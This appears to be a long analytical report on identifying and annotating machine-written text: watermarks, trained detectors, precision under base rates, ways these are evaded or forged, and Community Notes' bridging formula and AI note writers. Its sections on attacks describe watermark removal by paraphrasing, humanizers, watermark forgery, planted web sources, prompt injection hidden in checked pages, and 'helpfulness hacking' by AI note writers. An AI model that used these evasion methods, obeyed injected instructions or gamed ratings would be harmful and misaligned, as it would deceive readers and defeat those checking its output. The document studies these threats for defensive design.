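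The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since someone might identify a user from a series of replies even with names removed. The memo suggests deleting the names of neighbourhoods and shuffling the replies, and warns that relying on users to opt in could make the records much less reliable. The index would cover only free models, so it would miss a dealer's paid chatbot. Exact matching fails once somebody changes a word in the search phrase, and a match doesn't prove that the chatbot wrote the sentence first, since chatbots also repeat what users paste in. Developers could instead run the comparison privately for approved annotators, but those annotators would then depend on the companies whose models they monitor.

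### Watermarks

A watermark puts the evidence in the text itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known design, the *green list*. Before the model chooses each token, a random number generator seeded by the preceding text divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model is then slightly more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice the difference, but software that can reconstruct the lists can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

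Let $\gamma$ be the share of the vocabulary on the green list and $T$ the number of tokens in the text. Unmarked text should contain about $\gamma T$ green tokens, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}$. If the text actually contains $g$ green tokens, the test measures how many standard deviations this lies above the expected number:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

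Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and 60% of the tokens in a text turn out to be green. With 200 tokens, $z = (120-100)/\sqrt{50}$, or 2.83. With 25 tokens, $z = (15-12.5)/\sqrt{6.25}$, which is only 1.0. The proportion of green tokens is the same, but chance alone produces it much more often in a short text:

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance that unmarked text scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|
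| 25 | 15 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 50 | 30 | 1.41 | 8% |
| 100 | 60 | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 120 | 2.83 | 0.2% |
| 400 | 240 | 4.00 | 0.003% |

(The last column uses the normal approximation, which is rough for the shortest texts.)

A detector with a 1% false positive rate needs a $z$ of about 2.33. Text with this watermark reaches that, on average, at around 135 tokens, or 100 words, but individual texts vary. If each token has a 60% chance of being green, a 200-token passage passes the 1% test about 70% of the time, and a 25-token passage only about 7%. So the watermark would usually reveal a long AI-written review but would miss most one-line comments.

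Some deployed schemes work differently. Google DeepMind published one, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the version in Claude. A green list makes the model favour some words, but this watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between suitable words. In Anthropic's example, a model that has written "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "grey" or "overcast".

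A simplified version of SynthID-Text shows how this can leave a trace. Suppose the two words are equally likely. The model draws two candidates at random, and a secret key, combined with the preceding words, determines whether each candidate scores 0 or 1. The model uses the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, the model uses "grey" unless both draws were "overcast", so the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 75%. In the next sentence "overcast" may get the higher score, and over many contexts the model uses both words as often as before. The full scheme runs several rounds of this, like a knockout tournament. A detector with the key checks whether the text contains more high-scoring words than chance would produce.

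The method works only where the model has more than one plausible next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both draws will almost always be "Mathematica", so the key rarely affects the choice. Anthropic therefore expects a weaker watermark in factual passages and code. This is a drawback for an annotator, because the statements that most need checking, such as a sentence naming an award and its year, may leave the model little choice of words.

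OpenAI has published figures for its own watermarking scheme, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. The 17% in the title is the detection rate for edited text, and people can also edit text deliberately to evade a watermark.

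### Which companies watermark their text

OpenAI held off releasing a tool for years. In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had had a working one for about a year and was divided over releasing it (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). EU law seems to have sped up the process.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarking for models from the old Claude Opus 3 to the new Claude Fable 5.2. The watermarking applies worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it to one region. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings that control output randomness.

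OpenAI chose a narrower approach. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) describes watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company planned to add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Customers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can turn it on for some of those models. Google already marks most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age, and has released SynthID-Text as open-source software.

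A watermark indicates that a model chose the words, but it is an imperfect guide to who is responsible for them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that text might carry a detectable mark even if Claude had only proofread it. Anthropic's technical explanation suggests this is unlikely for light corrections, because nearly all the words remain the writer's own. A translation does carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. The Polish owner's honest complaint would therefore test positive, while the chatbot's selling points that the marketer reworded by hand would probably pass as human writing.

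Annotators may also struggle to access the detectors. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers, and to some companies that must check their own output. OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI labs also guard their keys. A fact-checking organisation could perhaps build an annotator on these services, but the developer of an independent browser plug-in probably couldn't.

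Each detector also recognises only its own company's watermark. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that anyone checking a text currently has to try each system. If none finds a watermark, the text may still come from a model that doesn't add one, or be too short for its watermark to be detected.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from examples how human and machine writing differ, so it needs neither a key nor the developer's cooperation. Some differences are easy to spot. For example, Anthropic mentions that AI models overuse the word "quietly" and the construction "this isn't X, it's Y".

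Early attempts were poor, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. General-purpose chatbots used to do badly too. When Desai and colleagues gave models a text and asked who wrote the prose, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

Their main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, reviews and other writing. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Among 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. A smaller sample of 860 documents shows how the results depend on the mixture of human and AI work:

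| Ideas and prose | Pangram 4.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human prose | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| AI ideas, human prose | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| AI ideas, AI prose | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Human ideas, AI prose | not scored | 78.6% | 81.2% |

(Each figure is the share of texts whose prose the system attributed correctly.)

The results in the last row look worse than they are because any AI edit makes a text count as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram's threshold for calling a text AI-assisted is higher, so Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on those texts. It matters little if an annotator treats a text as human-written when AI has only corrected a comma.

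One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs, so other tests are useful. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of 1%, because a detector with that rate would make no errors on 200 human texts about 13% of the time.

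*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so humans almost certainly wrote them. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI", but counting the label "mixed" as AI use produced many more false positives. For GPTZero, counting mixed labels and accepting low-confidence results raised the false positive rate about tenfold. Designing an annotator to catch partly AI-written reviews would mean accepting some of these extra false positives.

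Detectors' results have also conflicted more on real articles than on clean test sets. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an older version of Pangram on 1,000 newspaper articles. GPTZero classified as human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated, and it flagged 10 of the 500 that Pangram had classified as human. Nobody knows which detector was right, because the newspapers rarely disclosed how they had produced the articles.

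Companies that sell detectors claim better results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram claimed 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for an earlier version of its detector, and that GPTZero claimed 99.76% average accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.08%. The 97% that Desai and colleagues measured for a newer version of Pangram implies many more misses than Pangram's claim does, though the two figures come from different texts.

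These results mainly concern long English texts. The documents that Desai and colleagues collected average 751 words, and their count of false positives excludes other languages because some of the supposedly human texts may have been machine translations. The near-zero error rate may not hold for a 20-word comment or a review in Polish. Newer text may also be harder to classify. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human, although some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

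Track-record warnings also require knowing which company's model wrote the text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from eight other developers, the models tested were right at most 35% of the time. They usually attributed texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. A defensive system that relied on such guesses could blame one company for another's half-truths, which is a strong argument for Tarsney's "which bot" rule.

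Cost is less of an obstacle. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that performed about as well as Gemini, and $376 with Pangram at its standard price.

### How common machine-written text is

A detector's precision also depends on the base rate of machine-written text. If a tenth of 10,000 reviews are machine-written, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 950 reviews correctly and 90 wrongly, so its precision is about 91%. If only one review in a hundred is machine-written, the same detector flags 95 correctly and 99 wrongly, and its precision falls to about 49%.

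A lower false positive rate changes this a great deal. Pangram's zero errors in 9,687 documents are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%. The table compares that rate with 1%, keeping the true positive rate at 95%:

| Share of texts that are machine-written | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.03% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 49% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 76% |

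The right-hand column may now be realistic for long English articles, but it would be safer to plan for the middle column for short comments and other languages until somebody has measured the error rates.

A precision of 49% is acceptable if the annotator uses the detector only to choose which reviews to fact-check first. Nearly half of the reviews it prioritized would be machine-written, compared with one in a hundred overall. But if the annotator printed "AI wrote this" under every flagged review, it would wrongly accuse 99 human reviewers while correctly labeling 95 machine-written reviews.

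## How the system can be evaded or corrupted

Someone who wants to defeat an annotator may have any of three aims. A car dealer might want its AI-written reviews to pass as the work of happy customers. It might want a real customer's complaint to look machine-written, so that readers dismiss it. Or it might try to make the annotator write a bad note, such as one that discredits a rival's safety award.

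### The best any detector could do

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved an upper limit on a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1.

The limit depends on the *total variation distance*, or TV, between the two kinds of writing. Suppose 30% of machine-written reviews but only 10% of human ones contain the word "seamless". That is a gap of 0.2. TV is the largest such gap for any property of the text, however complicated. "This detector flags it" is also a property, so no detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Summing over all false positive rates gives the limit:

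$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. If it may wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem does not specify how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as models improve. Their estimates did shrink across four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, but they could only make those estimates by sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram had a 97% detection rate with no false positives. By the same inequality, this implies a TV of roughly 0.97 for ordinary English texts of several hundred words, which is evidence against the expected decline. The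 limit matters more for very short texts and for models trained to imitate particular people.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector often has more than one sample. An investigator who suspects a Twitter account of being a bot can read all its posts. If the samples are independent, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and AI posts approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. The number of samples needed rises with $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving it roughly quadruples the number needed. In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages by the same kind of author instead of one. Longer texts help for a similar reason.

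The two results are compatible. Suppose a poor detector catches 25% of machine-written comments and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. An annotator could use it to judge whole accounts by the number of flagged comments:

| Comments per account | Flags needed | Machine accounts caught | Human accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 20 | 3 | 91% | 8% |
| 100 | 15 | 99.5% | 0.01% |

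The top row applies to an annotator that sees one short claim from an unknown author. If the TV is 0.2, no detector can do better than that row. With thousands of posts from one account, the same weak evidence in each post adds up to more than enough for detection.

However, the table assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. If someone's natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector will repeatedly make the same mistake about her, so her hundred comments provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones would. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples and show that more of them are needed.

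A campaign can also keep each account's record short by spreading its statements across many accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, describe a single operator running thousands of AI personas that adapt to different communities. They propose looking for coordination between accounts, such as many of them changing their tone at the same moment. A defensive system could then examine the linked accounts' statements together, though the researchers expect swarms to vary their wording and timing to avoid detection.

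### Removing a watermark

A watermark makes machine text statistically different from human text, so the limit on AUROC doesn't prevent detection while the watermark remains. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that a determined attacker can always remove it. The paper calls a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the text significantly worse. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting.

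The proof that strong watermarks are impossible assumes that the attacker has two tools. One is a way to judge whether an altered text is still as good an answer to the prompt (a *quality oracle*). The other is a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality (a *perturbation oracle*). Repeating these changes must be able to lead from the original to a wide range of other good texts fairly quickly, a condition called rapid mixing. Watermarked texts are only a small fraction of all the good answers, so an attacker who keeps making changes that preserve quality will almost certainly end up with a text that has no watermark. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

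The proof guarantees that the text keeps its quality, but not its meaning. That is enough for a student who wants any essay that would get the same grade, or a dealer who wants any glowing review. It is less useful to someone who needs to keep a statement's exact wording.

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the attack lowered the average score of the green-list watermark from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, just low enough for a detector with a 5% false positive rate to miss. GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts to the altered ones.

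*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions and found them doubtful. After as many as 1,000 edits, language models could still tell which of two originals a text had come from in all 4,555 trials, so the mixing was not rapid. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% on a standard accuracy measure (F1) against human judgements. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, and about 10% of the time once people had rejected the texts whose quality had dropped. These results don't refute the theorem, and better models could make both assumptions more realistic.

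Other watermarks have done much worse against a single paraphrase. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) ran 200-token passages with Google's SynthID-Text watermark through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model. Detection fell from 66.5% to 1.5% at a 1% false positive rate. Sadasivan and colleagues had used DIPPER on 300-token passages with a green-list watermark. One pass lowered detection only from 99.8% to 80.7%, but five passes brought it below 20%. People rated 70% of those paraphrases as preserving the content well.

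Watermarks therefore work best at identifying AI text from people who don't try to hide that they used AI. People running a deceptive campaign can paraphrase the text or use a model that doesn't add a watermark.

### Disguising machine prose

Companies sell *humanizers*, tools that rewrite AI text so that trained detectors will classify it as human writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested one of them, Undetectable AI, on research abstracts that a Google model had written or rewritten. For abstracts of papers from 2023 to 2025, the tool reduced Pangram's detection rate from 86% to 3% and GPTZero's from 62% to 4%.

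Results vary widely between tools, and even for the same tool. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 commercial humanizers from the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard. Seven commercial detectors gave the output of the most evasive one, WriteHuman, an average 96% probability of being human. Undetectable AI's output got only 13%, the lowest of all, a few months after the other study had found it almost perfectly evasive. The two studies used different texts, settings and detectors, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Either way, an annotator's operator couldn't rely on figures that were a few months old.

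Ordinary paraphrasing is less effective at evading detectors than it used to be. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) passed text once through the paraphrasing model DIPPER and tested nine detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of unaltered human text. Binoculars, a widely used open detector, caught 68% of the paraphrased machine texts, compared with 74% of the originals. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered the figure to 30%. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a light rewrite by a small model never made ChatGPT's text harder to detect, probably because the small model added patterns of its own. A heavier second rewrite cut one detector's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

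Better paraphrasers weaken detection more. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), every method tested lost more than 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale when GPT-5 did the rewriting. The most accurate detectors aren't necessarily the most robust. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) found that their best-performing combinations of detectors lost the most performance under attack.

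Humanizing a text often alters its details, which could help an annotator. Each of the 11 tools that Wang and colleagues examined changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to text in quotation marks, which often wasn't anyone's actual speech, but ten of the 11 tools altered a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents. A humanized review may therefore get the year of the award wrong, and a system that checks facts could catch the error without knowing who wrote the review. Tools that evaded detection better were not reliably less accurate, so dealers can't count on a trade-off between evasion and accuracy.

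### What retraining recovers

Masrour and colleagues, who work at Pangram, retrained a detector on a small amount of humanized text. At its default setting, its detection rate for humanized essays rose from 73% to 97%. Its false positive rate also rose, from 0.3% to 3.4%. For an annotator, that is a poor exchange in many settings. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 reviews are machine-written and all of those have gone through a humanizer:

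| Detector | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 731 | 24 | 97% |
| After retraining | 975 | 306 | 76% |

Much of the retrained detector's gain came from flagging more texts of every kind. When Masrour and colleagues set both versions to a false positive rate of 5%, the old one already caught 95.7% of the humanized essays and the new one caught 98.3%. Still, the retrained detector caught 93% of the output from a humanizer they had built specifically to beat it. The later results for Undetectable AI suggest that such resistance may not last.

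Detectors can also assess a text's ideas separately from its style. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong et al., 2026) uses a language model to produce two altered versions of each text, one that keeps the ideas but flattens the style, and one that keeps the style but removes the ideas. An existing detector scores the original and both versions, and a statistical model combines the three scores. Humanizers mostly change the style, so the score for the ideas stays fairly stable. On humanized texts, this method improved AUROC by 22.3% over a strong baseline.

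General-purpose models may also help detect humanised text. Wang and colleagues tested an open humaniser on text from US federal agencies. At a 5% false positive rate, four specialised detectors caught 5% to 20% of its rewrites, while Jev, a general-purpose decision model that answered one plain question about who had produced the text, caught 57%. But the researchers used the test texts to choose the threshold that gave this false positive rate. At the ordinary threshold of 50%, Jev misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI, far too many for a public label.

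### Making human writing look machine-written

An adversary who can forge a watermark can attribute any text to a company's model. Sadasivan and colleagues used a large amount of output from a watermarked model to estimate which words the green list favoured, then built a tool that helped people write with those words. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, meaning it almost always scored the forged human texts above real machine texts. A rival could use such a forgery to publish something vile in a competitor's name, or to ruin that competitor's track record with a defensive system.

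The forgery covered only 181 common words and worked against a simple watermark that determined each green list from one preceding token. Green-list schemes now typically use three to five preceding tokens, according to Harel-Canada and colleagues, which should make the lists much harder to learn.

Developers' records, which Tarsney preferred to watermarks, can be manipulated to make human writing look AI-generated. Sadasivan and colleagues imagine a teacher who wants to accuse an innocent pupil. The teacher asks a chatbot to paraphrase the pupil's essay, and the developer stores the reply. A search for similar texts then matches the original essay to the stored paraphrase. The trick fooled their record-based detector every time. A dealer could do the same to an owner's complaint, although the complaint's publication date, which a private essay may lack, would show that it came first.

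Even invisible changes to a text may be enough to get its human writer falsely accused of using AI. Shill and Nandi added invisible characters to human texts, which can also happen innocently when people copy text between programs. Detectors set to flag 1% of clean human text then flagged as many as 98% of these texts in one collection and all of them in another. A better detector wasn't safer. One method flagged 2% of the altered human texts when it used a small underlying model, and 99.9% when it used the larger model that its developers recommend. Removing the invisible characters before detection brought the worst false positive rate back to 1%, so any annotator should do this routinely.

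### Who gets the false accusations

Detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts. Some of the theologians had probably used AI, since neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015. But abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary also tended to get higher scores, so people who write that way are more likely to be flagged whether or not they use AI. Very short texts also risk being wrongly flagged. When Shill and Nandi cut human-written texts to 50 words, RADAR, one of the detectors they tested, flagged 61% of them.

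People who use AI openly and only for limited help may fare worst. When a model lightly rewrote existing abstracts, the two commercial detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the period. The Polish car owner would probably be flagged for her translated complaint, while a dealer who paid for a good humanizer would not.

Schroeder and colleagues add that people can use false accusations to attack others. Once readers know that many accounts are bots, calling a critic a bot becomes an easy way to discredit her. An annotator that displayed the accusation under her posts would make it more believable.

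### Making the annotator write a bad note

An annotator that searches the web is only as reliable as what it finds there. The dealer could try to discredit the rival's award by setting up several websites that accuse the crash-test body of taking bribes. The annotator might then write a polite note that cites several sources but is false. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could flood the web with invented discussion, which would then enter the training data of later models. An annotator that searches as it works could pick up the same material within hours.

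They argue from what AI agents can do and do not measure how often such planting succeeds. Their point about crowds suggests a partial defence. Many opinions are better evidence than one only if people formed them independently, and the same is true of websites. An annotator that treats five sites repeating one story as a single source, and looks for the test data behind it, would be harder to fool than one that counts links.

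The text being checked can also be used to attack the system. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the text it must check as words, and may confuse the two. The dealer's page could include a sentence telling AI systems to report that the page needs no context. This is known as *prompt injection*. Masrour and colleagues found this weakness in some humanizers, which obeyed requests in the text they were supposed to rewrite and revealed their own instructions.

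An attacker can hide instructions to the annotator from human readers, so that nobody notices why it added no context. Cleaning the input removes some of this hidden text. In Shill and Nandi's tests, it restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters exactly to their originals. But cleaning doesn't remove instructions written in ordinary visible words. A safer design would probably limit the part that reads the page to extracting claims, which it would pass to a separate model with no access to the page.

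Attackers can also target the votes in systems where people rate notes. On Community Notes, bridging gives some protection. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) explains that the scoring formula attributes part of each rating to the rater's viewpoint and credits the note only with approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. A thousand fake accounts that all vote like one political party would therefore achieve little. But the formula estimates viewpoints from past ratings, so it can't distinguish two real camps from fake accounts that one operator uses to imitate both. The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, with their thousands of distinct personas, seem well suited to this.

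Li and colleagues propose that both people and AI write notes, but that only people rate them. This restriction helps only if the platform can keep AI personas from rating notes. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that identity checks will be enough, since millions of people lack formal identification and attackers can hijack verified accounts.

An attacker could also submit misleading notes that persuade honest raters. Li and colleagues worry about "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI learns to write notes that sound neutral and well researched but aren't accurate. As models improve, they could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. One proposed remedy is to have two AIs debate each note, one attacking it and the other defending it, before people rate it.

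An attacker may be able to disrupt the system just by submitting many notes. If raters supply 1,000 ratings a day, 50 new notes can get 20 ratings each, but 500 notes would get only two each. Flooding the queue with mediocre notes could therefore delay the note about the rival's award until the sale is over. Li and colleagues list rater overload as a risk of AI-written notes in general, but this risk, like the others they list, is so far a prediction without measurements.

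### Designs that work without detection

An "AI wrote this" flag is useless if detection fails, and harmful if an adversary can trigger it at will. Tarsney's policy of annotating only AI-generated text fails in a way that is harder to notice, because when an AI-generated review has been altered to pass as human writing, readers may take the missing note as a good sign. Forged watermarks can cause warnings about a particular model's track record to appear on text that the model didn't write.

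An annotator inside the dealer's chat window doesn't have this problem, and neither do Community Notes, Forethought's browser tools, or a system that rates a company or an account by everything it publishes. All of these are still vulnerable to planted sources and hidden instructions, and those that rely on votes are also vulnerable to fake raters.

The main drawback of ignoring authorship is that the system has more text to check. If a tenth of reviews are machine-written, a system that covers all reviews has to check ten times as many as one that covers only the machine-written ones.

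## "Context": how notes are chosen, written and approved

Community Notes on X is the closest thing to a large working annotator. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and since September 2025 AI systems have written them too. Community Notes covers posts by people and machines without trying to tell them apart, so it is only indirect evidence for Tarsney's proposal. It also deals with public posts, whereas the dealer's chatbot talks to one buyer at a time. But it has to do most of what an annotator would do, including picking claims, finding the missing context and deciding whether a note is good enough to display.

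An AI writer's note can have up to 280 characters and must link to a source, according to X's developer documentation. The note about the rival car's award has about 130 characters, so it would fit. Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0.

### Approval from both sides

If X simply counted votes, the side with more raters would decide which notes appear. Bridging avoids this with a formula that predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$:

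$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept $i_u$ is how much more generous this rater is than others. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side, the product of the factors is positive and the predicted rating rises. The note intercept $i_n$ is the approval left over after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoint, and serves as the note's helpfulness score.

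Every hour, the software estimates the values that best fit the ratings so far, which cover about three million notes and 1.5 million raters. Nobody sets the meaning of the viewpoint scale in advance, but in practice it closely follows politics, with left-leaning raters at the negative end and right-leaning raters at the positive end, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

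According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main formula publishes a note if the note's intercept is at least 0.40 and its factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass some smaller tests, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Its status can change for two weeks and is then final.

Suppose an AI writes in an article that minimum wages never destroy jobs, and two volunteers each write a note on it. One writes that minimum wages destroy jobs. The other links to two reviews of the research that reach different conclusions. The same 1,000 people rate both notes. Of these raters, 900 lean right (factor +1) and 100 lean left (factor −1), and each would give an average note 0.4.

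| | Partisan note | Balanced note |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 900 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 90% |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Published | No | Yes |

For the partisan note, the prediction has to be 1 on the right and 0 on the left, so $0.4 + i_n + f_n = 1$ and $0.4 + i_n - f_n = 0$. This gives an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5, so the note fails both conditions despite its 90% approval. The balanced note averages 0.9 on each side, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$.

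The example leaves out one feature of the real system, which pulls every intercept towards zero. The effect is the same as starting each note with about nine extra ratings that show no more approval than usual. If $k$ people have rated a note, and $\bar{r}$ is their average approval beyond what generosity and viewpoint explain, then

$$i_n = \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

With 1,000 ratings this hardly matters. With few ratings it matters a lot, as the balanced note shows:

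| Ratings so far | Balanced note's intercept |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.35 |
| 36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.46 |

A good note therefore usually has to wait for its 36th rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, reports that some notes are published with about 10. This can happen when raters who rarely like notes rate one as helpful. A second formula, in use since late 2025, can also allow notes to be published with fewer ratings after the main formula has evaluated them.

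The wait protects readers from notes that only a handful of friends have approved, but it also keeps many decent notes unpublished. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had met all the main formula's conditions except the score of 0.40. A third of them would have reached that score if they had received more ratings of the same kind. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

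Laprevotte proposes comparing each note with past decisions instead. A note would appear if its ratings were at least as strong, on eight separate measures, as those of five notes that X had already published, with some extra safeguards. Laprevotte replayed this rule on 857,256 notes. It would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. When both systems published a note, the rule would have published it a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Raters whom X had picked at random found the added notes somewhat less helpful, with 86% of their ratings positive compared with 91% for the notes X chose. The rule would also make it easier for a few colluding accounts to get a note published.

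For the car example, getting enough ratings is probably a bigger obstacle than bridging. People on the left and right have little reason to disagree about crash tests, but few volunteers are likely to rate a note about one dealer's claim.

### Who writes and who rates

The current division of labour, in which only people rate the notes, follows the proposal that Li and colleagues published in June 2025. They expected AI to be good at quickly combining widely available information, and people to be better at handling breaking news and niche subjects and at judging how readers will take a post.

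They also proposed using the ratings to train AI writers, which they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. One model learns to predict how various kinds of people would rate a draft. The system uses these predictions to estimate the draft's intercept, and rewards the AI writer when it is high. Li and colleagues warn that a simple version would soon settle on a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new approach.

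Tarsney's annotator would learn from people who had first looked into the question. Volunteers on X can rate a note after reading it once, so their ratings are weaker evidence that it is true.

X lets outsiders run AI note writers. Miller and colleagues describe the rules as of June 2026. A new writer first submits practice notes. Of its latest 50 notes, at least 95% must have working links and 98% must pass an abuse check. A small model called ClaimOpinion also estimates whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion, and too many low scores disqualify the writer. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later submitted notes for rating and 19 were still active.

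The number of notes that an AI writer may submit then depends on its *hit rate*, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes (excluding those with few ratings and no verdict). A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This standard is demanding, since human notes have a hit rate of only 1.4% on the same kind of count (10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful). An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

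X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, is by far the largest. It works under the same rules as outsiders and proceeds in several steps:

1. A small model estimates which posts are likely to get a published note, using the post's text, its author's history and how people are reacting to it.
2. Two versions of X's Grok model research the post and write up to three drafts each. One has had extra training on Community Notes data. Either can decline if the post needs no context or good sources are lacking.
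3. Further models try to reject the best drafts. One looks for mistakes that sank recent notes, and another compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages.
4. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute. Once three people have rated a note, it may delete the note if success looks unlikely.

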